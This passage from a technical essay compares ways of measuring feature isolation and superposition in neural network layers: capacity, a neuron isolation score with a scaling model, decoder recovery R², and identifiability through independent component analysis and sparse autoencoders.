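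Experimental evidence also supports this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely. A comparable number of units was needed from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used the MLP's outputs instead of neurons, because no nonlinear function singles out the axes there.

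Other studies have found smaller groups of neurons with recognizable roles. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists neurons that detect particular tokens, short phrases, and ranges of numbers in arithmetic problems. Together, these results suggest that the neuron axes are useful for describing computation. They don't show that each feature has one neuron, since a single grammatical choice involved 200.

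Someone who thinks of features as directions rejects the score for a different reason. The next weight matrix can compute any weighted sum of the neurons. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, the combination 0.71 (h_1 + h_2) recovers 0.91 of the variance of dice after the rotation, the same share that the first neuron recovered before it. On this view, the drop from 10 to 0.83 reflects only the choice of axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes features as directions that may involve two to five neurons, a tenth or more of the layer, or all of it. A score based only on the best neuron would be low for many such features even if the network could recover them perfectly.

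The disagreement is partly about purpose. Researchers need a high isolation score if they want to monitor the dice feature with a single neuron, but not if they want to know whether the layer has kept dice separate from poetry.

### What a clean neuron is worth

Dravid and colleagues use the score to predict how many features a network will isolate as it grows. The prediction requires a value for each score and a limit on how much isolation is available.

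They get the value by treating a neuron as a noisy communication channel. Dividing the readout by the loading W_jr gives z_r + ε, where the error ε has variance 1/s_r. They assume that the feature and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the Gaussian distribution. Before the readout, z_r has variance 1. For Gaussian variables, the reciprocals of the variances add, so after the readout the remaining variance is 1/(1 + s_r). The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v, a measure of uncertainty, is ½ log(2πe v). The readout therefore reduces the uncertainty about the feature by

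½ log(1 + s_r).

This is Shannon's formula for the information that a Gaussian channel can carry. It has diminishing returns. With natural logarithms, raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.35, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.04. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* gives a more general rule for Gaussian noise, in which the marginal gain in information is always half the remaining squared error.

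Let I_r be the importance of feature r, meaning how much a cleaner readout would help reduce the network's loss. It may reflect how often the feature occurs, how well it predicts the output and how relevant it is to the task. The total value, without the factor ½, is Σ_r I_r log(1 + s_r).

The limit comes from the variance of the layer. Interference can only lower a score, so s_r is at most W_jr²/σ² in the feature's best neuron. Adding this up over features gives at most the sum of all squared loadings divided by σ². If the total variance is no more than C_h N, for a constant C_h that doesn't depend on N, then

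Σ_r s_r ≤ κN, where κ = C_h/σ².

Before rotation, the pair has C_h = 1 and σ² = 0.1, so the budget is 20, and the two scores sum to exactly that. After rotation they sum to only 1.7, though the total variance is the same.

The weakest part of this argument is the value function. Scherlis and colleagues derived their division of capacity from the loss of a toy network. Here, the value function is defined for a hypothetical observer who sees only one neuron. The network's later layers take input from all the neurons, so it is unclear why training would reward a code that is easy to read one neuron at a time. Dravid and colleagues call their model phenomenological and leave deriving it from training to future work.

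### Dividing the budget

As in the division of capacity, the marginal value must be the same for every feature that gets a share, so I_r/(1 + s_r) equals some constant λ. Dravid and colleagues assume that importance falls with a feature's rank r as r^(−β), with β above 1 so that total importance stays finite. Let r_0 be the rank at which the score reaches zero. Then

s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1 for r below r_0, and s_r = 0 beyond it.

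To find r_0, they treat the rank as continuous and integrate the scores from rank 1 to r_0. Setting the result equal to the budget gives

κN = (r_0^β − β r_0)/(β − 1) + 1.

For large networks, the term r_0^β dominates, so the cutoff rank grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Features up to rank r_0/(1 + τ)^(1/β) score at least τ, so their number also grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Since β is above 1, it grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

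For β = 2, the budget equation simplifies to κN = (r_0 − 1)². The table uses κ = 1 and a threshold of τ = 3, at which a feature accounts for three quarters of its neuron's readout variance.

| | N = 10,000 | N = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r_0 | 101 | 201 |
| Features above the threshold | about 50 | about 100 |
| The same, as a share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Their mean score | about 200 | about 400 |
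| Their median score | about 15 | about 15 |
| Remaining score per other neuron | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Four times as many neurons produce only twice as many well-isolated features. Dravid and colleagues also predict what they call the Neuron Polarization Effect: the mean score above the threshold grows as N^((β−1)/β), while the average isolation left for each of the other neurons shrinks at the same rate.

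However, the typical neuron above the threshold, as measured by the median score, does not become cleaner as N grows. The score for any given feature does rise with N (at rank 10, from about 100 to about 400), but new features keep entering just above the threshold, and the distribution of scores keeps nearly the same shape except at its extreme top. A few very important features raise the mean. If an experiment found the typical isolated neuron becoming cleaner, that would be a result this solution doesn't predict.

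Treating rank as continuous also makes the counts too high. In the table's smaller network, the formula gives the top feature a score of 10,200, more than the whole budget of 10,000. *Three-Pronged Spectral Control for Federated Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning* (2026), which studies a different allocation problem with the same mathematics, proves the corresponding solution for a finite list. Applied here, that solution gives a cutoff rank of 78 and 39 features above the threshold for 10,000 neurons, and a cutoff rank of 156 and 78 features above the threshold for 40,000. Both numbers still double when the number of neurons quadruples.

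### Crowding is not what limits isolation

The limited resource in this model is variance. Neurons aren't scarce, since only 101 of the 10,000 need to be dedicated to a feature. The model is supposed to describe a network with more features than neurons, but the number of features, A, doesn't appear in the solution. Adding more features changes nothing as long as the list extends past rank 101. In a check on their simulation, Dravid and colleagues found nearly the same growth rates even with half as many features as neurons.

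Taken literally, the optimal solution contains neither the strongly superposed features nor the crowded, polysemantic background neurons that Dravid and colleagues describe. The inequality behind the budget becomes an equality only if the dedicated neurons contain no interference and all the other neurons have no variance. The optimal solution uses the whole budget, so 9,899 of the 10,000 neurons are silent. The unresolved features, which are those beyond the cutoff, have a score of exactly zero, so by the definition of the score they have zero loading on every neuron.

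One can fix this by reserving a fixed fraction of the variance for the background and treating its contribution to each dedicated neuron as extra noise. That lowers κ without changing the exponent 1/β. But the mixed neurons then come from an added assumption rather than from the optimization.

### How the noise floor affects the result

The budget is C_h N/σ², so it goes to infinity as the noise floor goes to zero. With β = 2 and 10,000 neurons, reducing the noise floor by a factor of 100 increases the number of features above the threshold from 50 to 500, and reducing it by a factor of 10,000 increases the number to 5,000. At a low enough noise floor, the formula allows more well-isolated features than there are neurons, which the proof above rules out. With no noise floor, each of N features can have its own neuron and an infinite score, so the number of isolated features is proportional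 to N.

The sublinear growth therefore depends on the noise floor staying fixed as networks grow. If the noise floor fell in proportion to 1/N, κ would grow in proportion to N, and for β = 2 the predicted count would grow linearly.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure this score. It depends on how many features a researcher lists, because a longer list gives a smaller noise floor, and on the units of the neuron's activation. If a neuron uses ReLU, one can multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes. Its squared loadings then become 100 times larger. With a fixed noise floor of 0.1, the score of a feature alone in that neuron rises from 10 to 1,000. This rescaling does not affect the correlations that Dravid and colleagues use to match neurons across models.

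The rotated pair's scores are less sensitive to the noise floor. They rise from 0.83 to 0.98 when the floor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and they never exceed 1 because the other feature still supplies half of each neuron's variance. Low scores caused by mixing are therefore fairly robust to the choice of noise floor, but the size of a high score may depend more on that choice than on the network.

### Total variance or variance per neuron

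The variance assumption limits only the sum over the whole layer, so a single neuron can have a very large share of it. In the finite version of the example, the most important feature gets about 62 percent of the total variance in one neuron with 10,000 neurons, and 61 percent with 40,000. Its share approaches a constant as the network grows, which explains why so little is left for adding new features.

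If instead each neuron's variance is at most C_h, the total is still at most C_h N. But no squared loading can exceed C_h, so every score is at most C_h/σ² = κ. With κ = 1, no feature can reach the threshold of 3.

With a larger κ, the outcome is very different. If feature r supplies a fraction f_r of the variance of a neuron that is at its limit, then

1 + s_r = (1 + κ)/(1 + κ(1 − f_r)).

The logarithm of this expression has diminishing returns in the score but increasing returns in f_r, the feature's share of a neuron. With κ = 10, two equally important features that split a neuron have a combined value of 2 log(11/6) = 1.2, while giving the whole neuron to one of them yields log 11 = 2.4. Splitting a neuron is never better than giving it to one feature, so the best solution gives each of the N most important features its own neuron and a score of κ.

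All the isolated features then have the same score, so the number above the threshold is N if κ reaches τ and zero otherwise. This number is not sublinear in N, and there is no polarization. These results follow from the definitions without any change to the value function. The scaling law in the original model thus comes from letting variance concentrate in a few neurons.

Dravid and colleagues justify their bound by citing initialization and normalization schemes that keep activations at a stable scale. But a scheme that starts all neurons at about the same variance supports the per-neuron limit equally well. Trained networks are the better test, and their variance does sometimes concentrate in particular neurons. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found MLP neurons in LLaMA2-7B whose activations reached about a thousand times the average magnitude.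 A neuron that did this on one token in a thousand would have roughly a thousand times the typical variance, so a uniform limit near the average is unrealistic for such layers.

But these outliers do not look like the model's most important features. An and colleagues found them in only a few early and late layers, mainly on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as periods. Their experiments suggest that the outliers help adjust the scale of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

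The residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs, is even more uneven. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten language models. Leaving out the first token position reduced the share from 97 percent to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. The measured share can therefore depend on which tokens a researcher includes. These figures don't measure how much variance one MLP neuron can have, because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

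Size doesn't make such concentration inevitable either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimizer. If the variance bound controlled how many features a network isolates, changing the optimizer might change the scaling law too.

### The assumed importance of features

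The exponent 1/β comes from an assumed fall in feature importance, which nobody has measured in a network. Dravid and colleagues report that the number of matched neurons grows with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, which would imply a β of about 1.4 to 2. But without an independent estimate of β, the model could fit almost any sublinear exponent.

Word or token frequency can be roughly compared with feature importance. Shi and colleagues note that measured token frequencies fall with an exponent near 1, just outside the range the model allows. At β = 1, the budget equation becomes κN = r_0 log r_0 − r_0 + 1. With κ = 1 and a threshold of 3, about 390 features are above the threshold in a layer of 10,000 neurons and about 1,320 in one of 40,000. The count more than triples with four times as many neurons, which is still sublinear but faster than the doubling predicted in the earlier example.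 However, frequency is only one part of importance, and a common token may be easy to predict.

In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the loss followed a power law in layer width almost regardless of how feature frequencies were distributed, as long as the model represented all the features. A power law in a network's loss is therefore weak evidence that feature importance also follows a power law.

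### Features that do not follow a bell curve

The logarithmic value, ½ log(1 + s_r), relies on features and interference both being Gaussian, but many features are absent from most inputs and so are not Gaussian. The value is too high if only the feature is non-Gaussian. It is too low if only the interference is non-Gaussian, because Gaussian noise removes the most information for a given variance, as *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (2012) explains. *An Alternative Proof of an Extremal Entropy Inequality* (2012) derives a similar lower bound from the error of the best linear estimate. Both results require the interference to be independent of the feature.

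If the feature is not Gaussian, the formula can give a value that is much too high. A feature that is present on half of the inputs and absent on the rest contains at most log 2 = 0.69 units of information. The formula reaches this value at a score of 3 and then keeps rising. For a feature present on 1 percent of inputs, the maximum is 0.056, which the formula exceeds at a score of 0.12.

This changes the allocation as well as the units. With Gaussian noise, the error in reading a present-or-absent feature falls roughly exponentially as the score rises, so very important features need only moderately higher scores than the others, which leaves much more of the budget for new features. For features present on half of the inputs, with β = 2 and κ = 1, the same marginal rule gives more than 1,000 features above the threshold in a layer of 10,000 neurons, compared with 50 for Gaussian features.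 This number grows in proportion to N. Features that vary in strength when present behave more like Gaussian ones, because a cleaner readout keeps revealing finer differences, and the number of them above the threshold can still grow as N^(1/β).

Like capacity, the score counts interference that is absent from most inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to both dice and poetry, but only 1 percent of passages contain poetry. Someone who knows that a passage contains no poetry can read the dice feature from that neuron with much less error than the score implies.

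## Third view: isolation matters through what a decoder can recover

Capacity and the isolation score both describe how well a linear readout works on average. Prieto et al. and Shi et al. instead consider how accurately a decoder, linear or not, can recover a feature's value from the activations. On this view, overlap between feature directions matters only through its effect on recovery, and sometimes it has no effect or even improves recovery.

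A decoder takes the activation vector h and returns an estimate ẑ_r of each feature's value. Its recovery R² for feature r is

R²_r = 1 − E[(z_r − ẑ_r)²] / Var(z_r),

where E denotes the average over inputs. It equals 1 if the estimates are exact and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the feature's average. It can also be negative. The value depends on the decoder and the inputs as well as on the feature directions.

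Prieto and colleagues use this measure in their definition of superposition, which requires recovery as well as overlap. A single decoder must reach an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set, where ε is a chosen tolerance. A feature in the set is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches that R² and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does. Dice and poetry, which linear readouts separate perfectly, are in linear superposition.

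Features can be easy to read even when their directions are nearly parallel. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) start with almost perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to all of them and another, almost perpendicular to the first, to all the readouts. Linear recovery still works on sparse inputs, because it only requires each readout to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, the cosine between any two feature directions is about 0.9, and the definition of capacity gives each of 10,000 such features a capacity of only about 1/8,100. Garg and colleagues also show that nearly parallel features cannot be recovered this way if all the directions and readouts have lengths close to 1.

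### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues' simplest example is an antipodal pair. Two independent features are each present with probability p, with value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Their directions are 1 and −1, so h = z_1 − z_2.

The best linear estimate of z_1 is p + h/2. For rare features, this is about ½ when only the first feature is present, −½ when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Its R² is exactly ½ for every p, the same as the pair's capacity.

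A ReLU decoder estimates z_1 as ReLU(h) and z_2 as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the decoder reports neither. That happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This reaches 0.95 at p = 0.048 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. No decoder can distinguish both features being present from neither being present, but when h = 0, an ideal decoder would output the probability that both are present. The table compares the three.

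| Probability p | Best linear R² | ReLU R² | Best possible R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ReLU decoder is better than the linear one only when p is below one third. Its advantage comes from sparsity.

### Three features in a plane

With three unit directions 120 degrees apart, a single active feature causes only negative interference. A ReLU removes it, so the decoder recovers any single feature exactly, whatever its strength. But adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the activation vector h, so no decoder can distinguish three equally active features from an input with no active features.

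Two active features are an intermediate case. If the first two have value 1, the ReLU decoder returns ½, ½ and 0, identifying the right features but halving their values. A more flexible decoder could correct this, because no other pattern of present and absent features produces the same activation vector. For three independent features, each present on 5 percent of inputs, the definitions give an R² of 0.67 for the best linear decoder, 0.97 for the ReLU decoder and 0.997 for the best possible decoder.

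The scale of a linear readout also matters. For these three directions, reading each feature along its own direction gives an R² of only ½ when the features are uncorrelated and measured from their averages. Multiplying the readouts by 2/3 raises R² to 2/3, because shrinking them removes more error from interference than it adds by distorting the signal. Shi and colleagues show that whenever A directions are spread evenly in this sense over N dimensions, the best linear readout reduces the total squared error by a factor of A/N compared with the unscaled readout. They also show that no linear readout can reduce the total error below A − N for uncorrelated features with unit variance, so the average linear R² is at most N/A.

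A low score on a linear measure of isolation doesn't show that a feature is missing from a layer. If features greatly outnumber dimensions and are uncorrelated, most of them must have a low linear R², even if a nonlinear decoder could recover them almost perfectly.

### Counting recoverable features

Shi and colleagues propose two measures for a whole layer. One, the packing degree, is the size of the largest set of features in superposition divided by the number of dimensions N. It depends on the tolerance and on the permitted decoders. For the antipodal pair with small p, it is 2 if any decoder is allowed, but 0 if decoders must be linear and the tolerance is below ½.

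A packing degree above 1 means the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. Low values are harder to interpret because the definition counts only features that overlap. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions might give 99 features a dimension each and store two more as an antipodal pair in the last one. All 101 features are recoverable if the pair is sparse, but the packing degree is only 0.02. A layer with perfectly isolated features scores 0. The measure therefore describes how much superposition a layer contains but is a poor guide to how many features are isolated.

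The superposition benefit measures whether overlap improves reconstruction. It is the lowest total squared error that any layer of the same width can achieve with perpendicular feature directions, minus the lowest error achievable with the actual directions. Both use the best decoder of the permitted kind. In the antipodal example, the perpendicular alternative stores one feature and guesses the average of the other, which gives an error of p(1 − p). If any decoder is allowed, the benefit works out to

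p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.05, this error is about 90 percent of the error of the perpendicular alternative, and at p = ½ the two errors are equal. With linear decoders they are equal for every p, because two half-recovered features have the same total error as one perfectly recovered feature and one missing feature.

Calculating either measure requires the feature directions, and whether anyone can find these from data is a separate problem.

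### How wide a layer must be

Suppose at most k of A features are active on any input, each with a value between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs so that one fixed linear map can read every feature to within ε, whichever k features are active. They prove that a width proportional to k² log A/ε² is enough. If the overlap between any two directions is below ε/k, k active features add at most ε of interference to any readout. Random directions have overlaps this small at that width.

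Their lower bound is nearly the same. For a fixed error tolerance, the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(A/k), even if the readouts don't have to point along the feature directions. The proof shows that in a narrower layer, some readout must pick up more than ε/k in magnitude from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so if k such features are active and no others are, the interference exceeds ε.

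Sparse optimization needs far fewer dimensions than a linear decoder. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that with suitable directions, a width proportional to k log(A/k) is enough for exact recovery. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ten times as many active features require ten times the width with this decoder and about a hundred times with a linear one.

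The required width grows quadratically partly because the readout must succeed on every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random directions and a fixed set of active features, and allows a small probability of failure. A width proportional to k log A is then enough for a linear readout. For a million features with 10 active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's bound without noise gives about 1,500 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' construction uses about 26,000 to guarantee success on every combination, with a 1 percent chance that the random directions are unsuitable. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might be too.

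Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not remove the quadratic width requirement. Garg and colleagues prove this for detecting whether features are present. If a readout's output is positive exactly when its feature is present, the weighted sum inside it already separates the two cases. The ReLU decoder scores well on the antipodal pair because R² averages over inputs and both features are rarely present together. Under the criterion used for the width bound, that one combination would be a failure.

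The two standards can also disagree in the opposite direction, because a rare feature can be easy to detect from a linear readout and still have a linear R² near zero. For example, a network might store a million independent features, about 10 of them active at a time, along random directions in 10,000 dimensions. A linear readout of one feature has a typical error of about 0.03, compared with a signal of 1, so a threshold at ½ would detect the feature almost perfectly. But each feature is active on only about one input in 100,000, so its variance is about 0.00001. The squared error of the readout is about 100 times larger, which gives an R² of about −99. Even the best linear decoder has an R² of at most 0.01, averaged across features.

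Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, calculate how much superposition can reduce a network's loss. Their autoencoder resembles the one Elhage and colleagues used, but it raises each readout to an odd power m instead of applying a ReLU. Each feature is nonzero with probability p, and its values are symmetric around zero. Perpendicular feature directions reduce the loss by order pN compared with always outputting zero. A linear decoder does no better, whatever the directions. With superposition, the reduction can reach order pN^m if m is at least 3, there are more than N^m features, and the features are sparse enough.

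This is possible because the power shrinks weak interference much more than the signal. The construction uses N^m directions with overlaps of order 1/√N. When one feature is active, the squared interference on each of the others is of order 1/N^m after the power is applied, so the total stays bounded. In simulations with 10 and 15 hidden dimensions, a cubic activation and 6,000 features, the loss followed the predicted pattern for very sparse inputs. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that ordinary training finds directions as structured as those in their proof.

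### When features are correlated

When features are correlated, interference can carry information about the feature being read, although most of these results treat it as noise. Suppose two features always have the same value and share one dimension, so that h = 0.71 (z_1 + z_2). Reading either one along its own direction gives ½z_1 + ½z_2, which equals the correct value. The R² is therefore 1, even though half of the estimate is interference and each feature has a capacity of only ½.

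Prieto and colleagues generalize this example. A linear autoencoder does best by keeping the data's top N principal components, the directions in feature space along which the data vary most. If the features are correlated strongly enough that they vary along at most N directions, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference on each feature is proportional to the feature itself. Real data meet this condition only approximately, but a ReLU and a negative bias can remove much of the remaining error.

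Training can favor projecting onto principal components even when the decoder is nonlinear. Representing many features at full length and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about one per feature, while projecting onto N principal components requires only N in total. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, therefore favors arrangements that use correlations between features.

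The effect first appeared in a synthetic test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear one would. With 6 to 10, it switched to antipodal pairs. With 12, the directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on common words in Wikipedia articles, which they divided into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used about 1.6 million blocks for training and about 180,000 for validation. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay.

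In a model with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle, matching how neighboring months co-occur in the text. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as in linear superposition and 4,073 others as in nonlinear superposition. They used a threshold of only 0.5, so many of these words may be recovered poorly.

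The model reconstructed some words almost entirely from context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on validation text, but the model barely reconstructed them when they were the only word in the input. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" and "Christmas" in 81 percent of the validation blocks that contained each word. The reconstruction of "Christmas" was only 0.2 when it appeared alone.

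Relying on this help makes recovery less accurate when words appear in unusual combinations, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where the usual evidence from "December" is missing. A high R² can therefore reflect a good guess from related features. If poetry appeared in exactly the passages that mention dice, a decoder could recover poetry perfectly from a layer that stored only dice. Meaningful geometry doesn't guarantee accurate recovery either, since even words with an R² below 0.3 formed semantic clusters.

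Some recognizable shapes do not come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the relative position of two US cities, such as whether Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair occurred only once, so there were no co-occurrence patterns to learn. The city vectors still contained a map, because the network had learned coordinates the task required.

### Which decoder the network uses

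Someone who prefers capacity or the isolation score can reply that the network has to read features linearly. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum before it applies its nonlinear function. It cannot use an elaborate decoder that a researcher runs outside the network. On this view, interference in the weighted sum impairs the network's computation, so linear measures should count it.

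The reply is convincing against sparse optimization, which no single neuron can carry out. It is weaker against the ReLU decoder, because a neuron applies its nonlinear function right after summing its inputs. One neuron can compute ReLU(z_1 − z_2), which recovers the first feature of a sparse antipodal pair almost perfectly, but recovering the other feature takes a second neuron. As Garg and colleagues note, the next layer has only as many linear readouts as it has neurons. If features outnumber those neurons, the layer can't compute a separate, cleaned-up copy of every feature.

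Linear readouts often work in language models. Garg and colleagues cite studies in which linear probes, linear readouts trained to detect a chosen property, recovered the sentiment of a text or the state of a game. Other studies changed a model's behavior by moving its activations along particular directions. The probe results show that the information is linearly available, but the model may decode it nonlinearly. The changes in behavior show that later layers respond to those directions, which is compatible with either a linear or a nonlinear decoder.

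Prieto and colleagues found more direct evidence in their city network. They kept only the directions in the city vectors that linear probes had identified as coordinates. This eliminated over 90 percent of the dimensions, but accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Removing those directions reduced accuracy to 22 percent, so the network clearly relied on linearly readable values. However, the coordinates were not in superposition, so the experiment doesn't show how a network reads features that interfere. The autoencoders trained on text don't show this either, because their designers chose the ReLU decoder.

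Large models may be able to decode features in more elaborate ways. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms for sparse recovery, and infers that language models could store features too densely for linear readouts to find. The proof is about what the architecture can represent, so it is not evidence that trained models decode features this way.

A network may also not need to recover individual features. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. For example, a neuron that detects games of chance could respond to the sum of the dice and cards features, so interference between them would not impair detection.

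## Fourth view: a trained network does not fix its features

Capacity, the isolation score and recovery R² all require a list of features and their loadings, which nobody has for a trained network. A sceptic can argue that such a list could never be determined from activations. If two lists fit the same activations equally well but imply different degrees of isolation, then no amount of data will show how isolated the features are.

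### The same activations from different features

Write the model as h = Wz, where z lists the A feature values and W holds the loadings. For any invertible matrix Q with A rows and columns,

h = Wz = (WQ)(Q⁻¹z).

The loadings WQ and the feature values Q⁻¹z therefore reproduce every activation vector exactly. The earlier example, which replaced dice and poetry with their sum and difference and changed one capacity from 0.8 to 0.96, had A = 2. More text doesn't help to choose between the two descriptions, because they give the same activation vectors for every passage.

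Assumptions about the features narrow the choice of Q. If both sets of features must be uncorrelated with unit variance, as the isolation score assumes, Q can only be a rotation or a reflection. We could also require independence, meaning that the value of one feature gives no information about the others. But independent Gaussian features with equal variance stay independent after any rotation or reflection, so for them this requirement does not narrow the choice of Q any further.

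Suppose dice and poetry are independent Gaussian features with variance 1, each with its own neuron, and each neuron has independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. Both neurons then have variance 1.1, and their covariance is 0. If we rotate the loadings by 45 degrees, each neuron has variance ½ + ½ + 0.1 = 1.1, and the covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two sets of loadings produce the same distribution of activations. But the isolation scores are 10 with the original loadings and 0.83 with the rotated ones.

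With Gaussian features, the activations don't determine even the number of features. Three features along unit directions 120 degrees apart produce a variance of 1.5 in every direction of the plane, and so do two features along perpendicular directions of squared length 1.5. Each feature has capacity 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the same activations fit a layer with superposition and a layer without it.

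This affects the value Dravid and colleagues assign to a clean readout, ½ log(1 + s_r), because they derive it by assuming that the features and interference are Gaussian. If a layer fitted that assumption exactly, its activations could not determine s_r. Their simulation avoids this problem because they chose the loadings to produce the scores they wanted.

A second network with the same features doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Let its activations be h′ = W′z plus its own noise. The covariance between neuron i in the first network and neuron j in the second is Σ_r W_ir W′_jr, which stays the same if we rotate both sets of loadings by the same Q. Mathematically, the two layers are one layer with more neurons. If dice has its own neuron in both networks, those two neurons have a correlation of 1/1.1 = 0.91. The correlation is the same if both neurons instead carry the same even mix of dice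 and poetry.

### What non-Gaussian features reveal

The main reply to the sceptic is that many features are not Gaussian, because they are absent from most inputs. Independent component analysis is the theory of recovering independent sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Its basic theorem requires the features to be independent and at most one of them to be Gaussian. Their directions must also be linearly independent, so there can be no more features than neurons. If these conditions hold and there is no noise, the distribution of activations determines the loadings, up to the order and signs of the features.

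This works because mixing independent variables makes them more Gaussian, which brings their kurtosis closer to the Gaussian value of 3. Suppose dice and poetry each have kurtosis 11. With the noise above, a neuron devoted to dice then has kurtosis 9.6, while a neuron with an even mix has kurtosis 6.3. A researcher could therefore check every direction in the plane and find the two with the highest kurtosis. If the features were Gaussian, kurtosis would be 3 in every direction.

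A more general theorem covers layers with more features than neurons. If the features are independent, none is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel, the distribution of activations determines every direction, even with Gaussian noise. But the distribution does not always determine the lengths of the directions, because a Gaussian part of a feature's variation can be indistinguishable from noise. Calculating capacity and the isolation score requires the lengths as well as the directions.

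Finding the directions is also harder in this case. For three features spaced at 120 degrees, kurtosis is the same in every direction of the plane, so it can't locate them. If the features are usually zero and otherwise positive, skewness can be used instead, because it peaks along exactly those three directions.

Independence is the condition least likely to hold in language models, since related features such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. When features are correlated, independent component analysis may find directions whose values are closer to independent than those of the features themselves.

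### What sparse features reveal

Sparse coding replaces independence with the assumption that only a few features are active on each input. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a theorem of this kind that allows more features than neurons and makes no assumption about the probability distribution of the feature values. It has four main conditions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of a bounded number of features with nonnegative values.
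- When a feature is present, its average value is not too small.
- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the fraction that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√A.
- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Any two lists that meet these conditions and fit the same activations must then agree closely, apart from order, scale and splitting. Splitting means that one list contains fragments of a feature that the other contains whole, such as "dice in board games" and "dice in casinos" instead of "dice". The theorem is asymptotic, meaning that the disagreement shrinks to zero as the problem grows, but it gives no explicit bound for a layer of a given size.

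With 10,000 features, the co-occurrence condition requires the fraction to be far below 1 percent, which rules out common features as well as related ones. A feature that is present on 20 percent of inputs and independent of the rest is also present on 20 percent of the inputs that contain dice. The feature "this text is in English" would therefore violate the condition in most collections of text.

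Chen and colleagues tested the threshold with 256 synthetic features in 48 dimensions, where three features were active at a time. A sparse autoencoder recovered far fewer of the features as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent.

They also prove that a simplified training algorithm finds the features if the feature directions are random, the autoencoder is wide enough, and all features occur about equally often, up to a logarithmic factor. Token frequencies are far from equal. With the measured exponent near 1, the most common token appears roughly 10,000 times as often as the 10,000th.

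*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a theorem with conditions that are easier to check. Under these conditions, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data must learn nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same entries, up to order and sign. Both autoencoders must reconstruct almost every input accurately. No two entries may always occur together, and the values of the active entries must vary enough. The last condition applies to the combined set of entries active on two randomly chosen inputs. For any values z of those entries, the sum of their directions, weighted by z, must have a squared length between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z, for some small δ. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other fail this condition if all three are in the set, because they sum to zero when their values are equal.

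The disagreement between the two autoencoders goes to zero as their reconstruction error does. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activation vectors scaled to length 1. This is far from the limit of zero error, where the theorem guarantees agreement.

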